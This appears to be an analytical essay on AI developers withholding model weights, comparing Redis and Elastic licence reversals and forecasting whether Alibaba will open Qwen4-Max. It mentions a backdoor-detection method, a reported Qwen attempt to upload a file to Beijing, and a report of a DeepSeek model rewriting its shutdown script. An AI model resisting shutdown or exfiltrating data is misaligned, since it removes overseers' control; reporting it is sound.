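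The maker of a derivative model has to repeat the fine-tuning on a corrected parent model to remove an inherited flaw. If the developer has stopped openly releasing weights for that line of models, there may be no corrected parent to use.

Knowing a model's ancestry therefore helps defenders too. The lineage paper proposes to reconstruct it from the models themselves. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to the text it trained on, and the researchers expect its descendants to inherit some of that increase. Comparing the increases across several models should show which came first. A company could use this to check whether a contractor started from the model named in the contract.

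The same paper cites a method by Zhong and Raghunathan for detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The method uses the weights of the model that the derivative came from and works less well without them. If a developer deletes its old models from download sites when it closes a line, the derivatives will stay in use, but their owners will find it harder to check them for backdoors.

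## Forecasting the loss of trust and the chance of reversal

Redis and Elastic both put their main products back under an open source licence, Redis after about 13 months and Elastic after about 43. Few Redis users had left by then, but the outside contributors who left have mostly stayed away. An AI developer can reverse course faster, by releasing its next model openly, but it has fewer ways to convince people that it won't close the one after that.

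Trust is easier to forecast if it is defined by things outsiders can observe. Users and outside contributors may leave, Linux distributions (which package software for their users) may drop the product, and people may stop believing the owner's promises. Each of these can also have causes unrelated to trust.

### Redis from promise to reversal

In August 2018 Redis, then called Redis Labs, added the Commons Clause, which bans selling the software, to some of its add-on modules. Many people thought the license of the Redis core had changed too. Redis (2018) replied that the core "is BSD and will always remain BSD". Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, made the same promise and explained that the core was ten years of collective work that should be as available as possible. Redis repeated the promise in February 2019.

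Edge (2018), in *Redis modules and the Commons Clause*, questioned from the start whether the Redis core would keep its BSD licence. The company had a contributor licence agreement (CLA) for at least some contributions, so it or a future buyer might be able to relicense the core. Edge also noted that the company had complained in its announcement that the BSD licence let cloud providers sell Redis, and had said this had to change.

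On 20 March 2024 the company moved the core to source-available terms, starting with version 7.4. Redis (2024) answered 24 questions about the change without mentioning the promise. Cloud providers would have to sign an agreement to offer new versions, and contributors would have to accept the CLA. The company told everyone else that nothing had changed for them, and said it would keep fixing critical security flaws in the BSD versions until version 9.0 came out. According to DevClass' *One year ago Redis changed its license*, Madelyn Olson, an Amazon engineer on the five-person core team, told a conference that she learned she was no longer a maintainer when the company deleted the role from its governance documents.

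On 1 May 2025 Redis added the AGPL as a third license option, starting with Redis 8. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, the company's chief executive, Trollope (2025), admitted that the 2024 change "hurt our relationship with the Redis community" but argued that it had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, Valkey.

Redis changed its licence in 2024 because it wanted cloud providers to pay for the code they hosted. Microsoft publicly backed the change, but Amazon and Google switched to Valkey, which costs them no licence fee. The new licence stopped them from selling Redis's newest work without paying for it, but it also gave Redis a well-funded competitor.

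The company chose the AGPL in 2025 even though its earlier objections to that licence still applied. It had moved its modules away from the AGPL in 2018 because the licence didn't stop cloud providers from selling the software and because some large companies forbade their staff to use it. By 2025, however, Amazon and Google had a BSD-licensed alternative and little reason to host Redis under stricter terms, so the company gave up less by returning to the AGPL. In a post about the switch, Sanfilippo (antirez) wrote that colleagues had argued for the AGPL long before he rejoined the company in late 2024, and that the SSPL had failed to win acceptance.

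### What users said and what they did

The most quoted evidence of lost users is a 2024 survey in which 70% of Redis users were looking to move to alternatives (Leonard 2024, *Database dust-up*). Percona, which ran the survey, contributes to Valkey and planned to sell support for it.

The survey has further problems, most of which its report discloses. Mitroshkina's *Key-Value Stores* describes 151 responses, which Percona gathered mainly through its own website, mailing list and social media accounts. Percona offered a raffle prize and had to deal with several fraudulent entries. The survey also excluded people who hadn't heard about the licence change, who are the least likely to leave because of it. The report gives the share seeking alternatives as 75% in one place and "over 70%" in another.

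Few respondents to the same survey had moved. About 67% still used Redis as their main store of this kind, while about 8% used Valkey (23.5% of the remaining third). Some used other alternatives and may never have used Redis as their main store, so the survey can't give an exact rate of departure. Large companies said they needed time for testing, and the survey closed only four months after the change.

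Two years later, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found a similar balance in another group. In 2026, 53% of developers using the web framework Django stored temporary data in Redis and 7% used Valkey. The groups differ too much to show a trend, but the gap would probably be smaller if users had left Redis en masse. Redis's marketing chief, Keith Messick, had told Leonard that most customers didn't mind the change because it affected only companies that resold Redis as a service.

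Some users may have switched without noticing. antirez (2025) pointed out that people who ask their system to install Redis and receive Valkey won't care if they use only the basic commands. They might still say in a survey that they use Redis. Even so, a forecaster who sees 70% of users "considering" alternatives should expect perhaps a tenth of all users to switch within a year or two.

### Contributors and distributions

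The loss of contributors was much larger. The outsiders who had made more than half of Redis's commits stopped contributing regularly within six months, and many of them went to Valkey. Visser's broader count for Percona, in *Community Erosion Post License Change* (2025), shows a milder result. Of 24 people who had contributed in the four months before the fork, nine stopped, two did less and 13 did more. These 24 include Redis's own employees, who increased their work after the change.

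Adopting the AGPL did not bring outside contributors back to Redis. Visser found that by November 2025 the company's employees were doing most of the work on it. Valkey averaged 80 proposed code changes a month in 2025, compared with 42 for Redis. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found a narrower gap in commits, with Valkey slightly ahead in most months. It also found that Redis was still mostly the work of one company a year after the reversal. Amazon, Google and Percona are RedMonk clients.

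Loss of trust is only part of why contributors left Redis. Many of them work for companies that sell hosted databases, and those companies would have had a reason to support a free fork even if they had trusted Redis completely.

Linux distributions give cleaner evidence, because a distribution's reason for leaving can differ from its reason for not returning. Fedora doesn't allow software under the SSPL, so it would have had to replace Redis even if its packagers had trusted the company. Arch Linux's *Valkey to replace Redis* also cited the licence, and gave users about two weeks to switch. Redis then added the AGPL as a licence option, which removed the legal objection before Arch had finished the replacement.

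Arch's packagers discussed whether to keep Redis after all. Peters (2025), who wanted to keep it, counted three people for keeping it, three for excluding it for a year and then reconsidering, and one for dropping it with no plan to return. Arch went ahead with the removal. One packager objected that the CLA still let the company change its terms at any time. Another said that a Redis product manager had contacted several of them without apologising for the licence change. Seven volunteers are a tiny sample, but their answers are more informative than survey responses because they had to make a decision.

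Fedora had not taken Redis back by October 2025. That month, *Valkey version 9.0* (2025), from Remi's RPM repository, said only that somebody "may" propose its return. Antirez argued that distributions should offer both Redis and Valkey because their features had already diverged.

Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, wondered in The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source* how long Redis would stay open source this time. Vadim Tkachenko of Percona argued there that each licence change forces companies to review their legal risks again and perhaps rebuild their systems, so repeated changes erode trust further even when the latest one is welcome. Percona gains from such doubts about Redis, but Tkachenko is right that customers face this work whether a licence becomes more or less restrictive.

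### Elastic and the rate of reversal

Elastic returned to open source eight months before Redis, in much the same way. Its founder, Shay Banon, blamed the 2021 license change on confusion that Amazon's service had caused in the market. He wrote for Elastic that the change was painful but had worked, because Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork. He denied that returning to open source was an admission of error.

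| | Elastic | Redis |
|---|---|---|
| Left open source | 3 February 2021 | 20 March 2024 |
| Added the AGPL | 29 August 2024 | 1 May 2025 |
| Time to reversal | About 43 months | About 13 months |
| Original licence | Apache 2.0 | BSD |
| Source-available options | Kept | Kept |
| Fork afterwards | Amazon moved OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation 18 days later | Valkey continued under the BSD licence |

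Foster is the source for the dates, but not for the original licences or the options each company kept. Neither company restored its old permissive terms. A company that wants to build either product into closed software still has to accept a source-available licence, buy a commercial one or use the fork.

Peter Zaitsev, Percona's founder, asked in ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source, but can it regain the community’s trust?* whether Elastic might change its licence again when it suited the company. OpenLogic, which sells support for open source software, found that OpenSearch had about half as many users as Elasticsearch in 2024, but left open whether people who had adopted a fork would switch back. Elastic had few outside contributors to win back because it had almost none before 2021.

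Elasticsearch, Kibana and Redis have returned to an open source licence, out of roughly 18 relicensed projects in Foster's count. That is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 39%, calculated by the same method as for forks. The interval is again too narrow, because it treats Elasticsearch and Kibana as independent cases although they returned together.

A forecast also needs timing, which the share doesn't include. If the 18 changes were spread evenly between late 2018 and late 2024, they are now about five years old on average. Excluding the time after each reversal leaves about 84 project-years, in which three reversals occurred, or 3.6% a year. At that rate, a project that relicenses today would have about a 7% chance of reversing the change within two years and 13% within four.

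A successful fork makes reversal more likely, but it also leaves users with less need of it. Outsiders forked the products of three companies in Foster's count, and two of the companies, Elastic and Redis, later returned to open source licensing. HashiCorp had not done so as of Foster's March 2026 timeline. Laplace's rule gives a company whose product is forked a (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 60%, chance of reversing, with no time limit. Banon and Trollope both said the restriction had served its purpose once the cloud companies were busy with their own version. Zaitsev suspects that competition from the fork forced Elastic to reverse.

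### What makes a promise hard to break

The company's 2018 promise was clear, public and easy to check, but the company still broke it, which it could do because nobody else had to agree. A commitment is more credible if the owner needs someone else's consent to break it.

Foundation ownership meets this test for the licence. GitHub also counts neutral ownership of the trademark in a project's favour, because a company that owns the name can restrict its use. When Redis changed its licence in 2024, it also stopped other companies from using "Redis" or "for Redis" in product names. A Linux Foundation executive said of Valkey that foundation ownership rules out surprise licence changes, according to ITPro's *Linux Foundation unveils Redis alternative, 'Valkey'*, though the foundation had just launched Valkey and was promoting it. Foundation ownership also doesn't guarantee stable releases,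 as Linkerd's lack of them shows.

Contribution terms can also bind an owner if outsiders contribute under a copyleft licence without a CLA, because each contribution then makes relicensing harder. Redis could have made its return much more convincing by accepting AGPL contributions on those terms, but it kept its CLA.

Published rules are the weakest of the three because the owner can rewrite them and outsiders can't enforce them. GitLab promises that its open edition will have every feature essential to running a large code-hosting site, with no artificial limits on users or performance, and that most new features will be open source. It rejects delayed publication because it wants people who run the open edition to have the latest security fixes. Rules this detailed let outsiders notice small retreats before a large one.

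### What an AI developer could offer

These commitments transfer poorly to AI models, mainly because outsiders don't contribute to the weights.

| Software commitment | What stops the owner from breaking it | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A foundation owns the project and its name | The foundation must agree | A foundation holds the training data and code, and has money to train a successor |
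| Copyleft licence without a CLA | Outside contributors must agree | None, since the developer makes the weights alone |
| Licence that opens the code on a fixed date | Users already have the code and the licence | A third party holds the weights and must publish them on the date |
| Published rules | Only embarrassment | A published release policy |

The fixed date needs the most adjustment, because users have no copy of a model's weights if the developer withholds them. The developer could deposit a copy with an independent agent under a contract with its customers, who could then sue if the agent or the developer failed to publish. However, the extra copy would give thieves another target.

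A binding promise to publish a model can also conflict with safety. If tests reveal a dangerous capability after the developer has made the promise, it should be able to cancel the release. A sensible contract would allow this only if an outside evaluator agreed that the model was too dangerous, because a developer that could decide alone could cite safety whenever it wanted to keep a model closed for commercial reasons.

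An irrevocable licence is a more modest promise. Unlike Meta's Llama licence, it protects the version a company already uses, but it gives no assurance about the next one. Moonshot and Alibaba have earned some credibility by publishing weights by the dates they promised, but each promise covered one model and a wait of less than two weeks.

### Trust in access and trust in safety claims

A company that builds on an AI model needs to trust that later versions will remain available on acceptable terms, and that the developer's statements about dangerous capabilities and safeguards are accurate. A database company that relicenses usually damages only the first kind of trust, because the code stays readable and outsiders can still look for security flaws in it. An AI developer that closes its next model also takes away the means of checking its safety claims.

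Trust in a developer's safety and trust in its reliability as a supplier can move in opposite directions. A developer that withholds a dangerous model may look more responsible about safety but less reliable as a supplier. A company may doubt the safety of an open Chinese model, perhaps because of Cohere's report that a Qwen model tried to upload a file to Beijing, and still rely on it because it already has the weights and can run them on machines without internet access. A single question about whether people "trust" a developer would mix up the two kinds of trust.

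#### Meta

Signs that Meta was losing developers' trust over access appeared before it closed its flagship model. In April 2025, Willison (2025) wrote that Llama's licence was becoming a liability now that Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen offered real competition, because it was just restrictive enough to tip the choice towards another model. This is one developer's opinion, but Tkachenko attributes the same calculation to companies facing Redis's licence changes. When Elastic returned to open source, Brock said that AI models whose licences demand payment for commercial use interrupt the free flow of code just as the SSPL does.

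Llama's small presence on OpenRouter in August 2026 is consistent with lost trust, but better models from competitors could also explain it. Companies can keep running Llama 3 without trusting Meta, because they need nothing more from it. A clearer sign of trust would be how many new projects choose Meta's next open model, if it publishes one, compared with equally capable rivals.

#### Alibaba

Alibaba published a Max model in August 2026 and withheld the next one in November. The billions of Qwen downloads the company reports can't show how users reacted, because a cumulative total never falls. It would be more useful to track monthly downloads of each new model, particularly models from before and after the November decision, and the share of new derivatives that start from Qwen.

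Alibaba's smaller models are still under the Apache License, so most of its users have lost nothing they were using. Only companies that could run a Max model have a reason to feel misled, and the August release remains available to them. I therefore expect few users to leave because of the closure alone, and more to leave if Alibaba stops publishing its small models or puts restrictive terms on them.

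#### How likely a return is

An AI developer can reverse a closure more easily than a software company can, because it only has to publish its next model. Alibaba changed direction twice in four months. The reversal rate for software companies, about 7% in two years, is therefore probably too low for AI. The 25% chance that Alibaba opens its next Max model is probably too high for a company that lacks Alibaba's habit of publishing. For Meta, a 20% chance of publishing a flagship's weights within two years of closing seems reasonable. This figure is a judgement, and it should rise if an American rival releases a strong open model.

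A reversal should also restore less than it did in software. When Redis reversed its license change, most of its users had stayed because moving a working database is risky. AI customers can switch models more easily, and many will have done so by the time a developer reverses its decision. They may well come back for a better model but will probably keep a second supplier.

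## Combining the steps into one forecast and scoring it

Forecasting AI releases from relicensing history is reasoning by analogy. Researchers have tested this method, and it helps if the forecaster considers several analogies and settles on a rule before looking for an answer. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is a good worked example because Alibaba launched it in November 2026 without releasing its weights and could still publish them.

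### Evidence on forecasting by analogy

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile bid for a phone company and a quarrel between two countries over water. The researchers disguised the conflicts and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts just chose an outcome. Others first listed similar cases they knew, rated each for similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its result to one of the outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the most similar case as that expert's forecast.

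Forecasts from analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts and 28% for random guessing. Their accuracy was 38% when the expert could think of only one analogy and 56% with two or more. It rose to 60% when the expert also had direct experience of the closest case, though that figure is based on only 23 forecasts.

The rule also did better than the experts who supplied the analogies. In 22 cases an expert's own forecast contradicted the expert's analogies. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule, applied to the same analogies, would have been right 45% of the time.

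Higher confidence did not mean greater accuracy either. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a related study of unaided experts in which 28% of 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of 35 low-confidence ones.

Eight conflicts are a small sample. The one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.04, which would be about 0.08 in a two-sided test. In the nurses' dispute, the unaided experts did better. The experts were also not randomly assigned to methods.

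The best-known argument for reference classes is an anecdote that Green and Armstrong retell from Kahneman and Lovallo. Daniel Kahneman was on a team designing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had fared. About 40% had given up, and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The experienced member had known the other teams' record but didn't use it until Kahneman asked.

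### How much 18 cases can support

The estimated fork rate is 28%, but with only 18 cases its interval runs from 12% to 51%. That range rules out a rate of 5% or 70%, but it is too wide to distinguish 20% from 35%. Estimating the rate to within ten points either way would take nearly 80 independent cases.

A forecaster can use such a record to choose between "unlikely" and "about even", but whether to start from 28% or 30% isn't worth arguing over. Strong facts about the case at hand should move the estimate by ten points or more.

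### Will Alibaba publish the weights of Qwen4-Max?

The question needs an explicit date because the sources disagree about when the release happened. Stan reports a limited preview on 11 November and the launch on 16 November, so a 90-day period starting at launch would end on 14 February 2027. 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, a Tencent News article, puts the release in September, which would end the period in December.

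The forecast is correct if Alibaba lets the public download the full 2.4-trillion-parameter model by the deadline, under any licence, even without image input. Smaller Qwen4 models and leaks don't count. Searching for the name "Max" could miss the release, because Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

The question was still open as of 5 December. In the Korean PyTorch forum post *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, 박 (2026) reported finding no Qwen4 weights on Hugging Face on 17 November. When Alibaba released the first small Qwen4 model on 4 December, Faisal reported that Qwen4-Max was still available only through the company's API.

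#### The starting rate

Alibaba opened one of the five Max generations before Qwen4, so Laplace's rule gives a 29% chance, (1 + 1) / (5 + 2), that it opens Qwen4-Max. The 25% estimate for the next Max model counted Qwen4-Max as closed, so it can't be used to forecast whether Qwen4-Max opens.

Of those five models, Qwen3.8-Max is the closest to Qwen4-Max in size and date, so Green and Armstrong's rule might pick it and predict a release. But Alibaba promised at launch to release Qwen3.8-Max's weights and made no such promise for Qwen4-Max, so the other four, which also launched without a promise, are better analogies. Alibaba opened none of those four, so Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17%. That estimate is above zero only because the rule adds an imaginary success. A wider class of seven flagships whose developers withheld the weights, including Google's and OpenAI's, also has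 no openings and gives 11%.

Nineteen days have passed. If the 17% chance were spread evenly over the 90 days, it would now be 14%. But Moonshot and Alibaba took less than two weeks over each of their 2026 flagship releases. If half of that chance fell in the first two weeks, the chance is now 0.083 / (1 − 0.083), or 9%.

#### Adjustments

Adjustments should use only facts that Alibaba's decision in November didn't already reflect. Competition from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong open rival, is not a reason to raise the estimate now, because its weights were public before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. Nor is the August licence, which Alibaba could have reused and chose not to.

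Some news since the launch suggests that Alibaba may keep the model closed. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors on 19 November that apps running on the same model are easy to replace (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高*). Wu was talking about apps, not the closed weights, but his remark suggests a motive for reserving the best model for Alibaba's own products.

On 3 December DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with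 them. If DeepSeek holds back its strongest models, Alibaba will feel less pressure to publish its own.

Other news makes a release more likely. 饶 reports that Wu expects new export controls to make Alibaba's chip supply less certain. Scarce capacity makes outside hosts more useful. Because the small Qwen4 model has been released, common programs for running models now support the new design, so Alibaba has one less technical reason to wait.

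Alibaba's losses are weaker evidence than they look. Its AI laboratory and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion. They lost even more in the second quarter, 13.9 billion, and Alibaba still opened Qwen3.8-Max within weeks of that quarter's end.

Together these facts lower the estimate from 9% to 7%. A reasonable range is 3% to 17%. The top comes from starting at 29% and making the same allowance for the first two weeks, and the bottom from starting at 11% and giving more weight to Wu's remark and DeepSeek's policy. The range covers defensible choices of method and is not a statistical confidence interval.

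#### What would come with the weights

The next forecasts apply only if Alibaba publishes the weights by 14 February, and they cover what it would publish in the same week.

| Part | Evidence | Probability, given a release |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights of the full model | Alibaba published base versions of smaller Qwen3 models but not of the largest | 15% |
| A new safety classifier | Qwen3Guard came out about five months after Qwen3 | 15% |
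| At least one numerical result from a hazard test | OpenAI and Moonshot published some, and Alibaba says it did safety work on Qwen4-Max that it could show results for | 35% |

The first two figures are far below the 75% and 63% for all six commercial developers, because the developers' rates cover a whole model family over a longer period. The third figure is mostly judgement.

The chance that Alibaba publishes both the weights and a hazard result is 7% × 35%, or about 2.5%. Multiplying the three conditional figures would understate the chance of all three parts, because a company that makes an effort on one is more likely to make an effort on the others.

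### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. It is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A 25% forecast that Alibaba will publish the weights scores 0.25², or 0.0625, if it keeps them closed and 0.75², or 0.5625, if it publishes them. The 7% forecast scores 0.0049 and 0.8649 in the same two cases.

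If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the average score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster controls only the second part, which is zero when f equals p, so nobody gains on average by exaggerating or hedging. Someone who forecasts 25% when the true chance is 7% adds 0.18², or about 0.03, to their average score. The 7% forecast has the better expected score as long as the true chance is below 16%, halfway between the two forecasts.

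You can't tell from one question which forecaster has the better method. Suppose someone forecasts 7% for Qwen4-Max, 86% for an open flagship from a Chinese startup and 80% for the next dated promise being kept. If the first doesn't happen, the second does and the promise is broken, the scores are 0.0049, 0.0196 and 0.64. The average is 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A dozen or more dated questions would give a fairer comparison.

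The simple open core forecast that developers withhold their flagships was right for 8 of 17 models. If it is made with complete certainty each time, the same arithmetic gives it a poor score of 9/17, or 0.53.

### Common errors

Counting only famous cases gives a starting rate that is too high. A forecaster who remembers only Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max would use Laplace's rule to give Qwen4-Max an 80% chance of open release, which scores 0.64 if the model stays closed. A forecast with no list of models that stayed closed is a sign of this mistake. Green and Armstrong describe a more serious example, in which American officials approved an oil refinery in Maine by comparing the site with one British port, Milford Haven. The port hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

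A forecast question works better if it asks what a particular kind of user will be able to download on a particular date. Forecasters who treat a licence change as a loss of access usually word the question too loosely. For example, the answer to "Will Moonshot restrict its next model?" is yes if Moonshot raises its fee for large hosts and also if it withholds the weights. An insurer that runs Kimi on its own machines loses nothing in the first case but can't run the new model in the second. The question also misses cases like Linkerd, where access narrowed but the licence never changed.

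A forecaster should base most of the estimate on what the company did in similar situations, and let its statements move the estimate by a few points at most. A forecaster who assumes that the company's stated reason explains its decision will change the estimate with every announcement. Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's weights even though, according to Stan, it had removed training data that would improve the model's attack skills and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It did this work before the launch, but someone who thinks safety decides releases might take it as a sign that Alibaba will now publish the weights.

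Forecasts that ignore rival models overstate how well withholding works. In Commey's model, an attacker can get a substitute by several routes, and the rates for each route are added together. Suppose attackers would need a year on average to steal or copy a model like Qwen4-Max, a rate of 1 per year, and a comparable open model will appear in six months on average, a rate of 2 per year. The combined rate is 3 per year, so the average wait is four months. The chance that attackers still have no substitute after half a year is e^(−1.5), or 22%. A forecaster who considered only theft and copying would put it at e^(−0.5), or 61%.

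Rivals' releases also affect whether a developer opens a model. In July 2026, Alibaba had released four Max models, all closed, so Laplace's rule would have given the next one a 17% chance of being opened. After Kimi K3 came out, Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max, and the 17% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.69.
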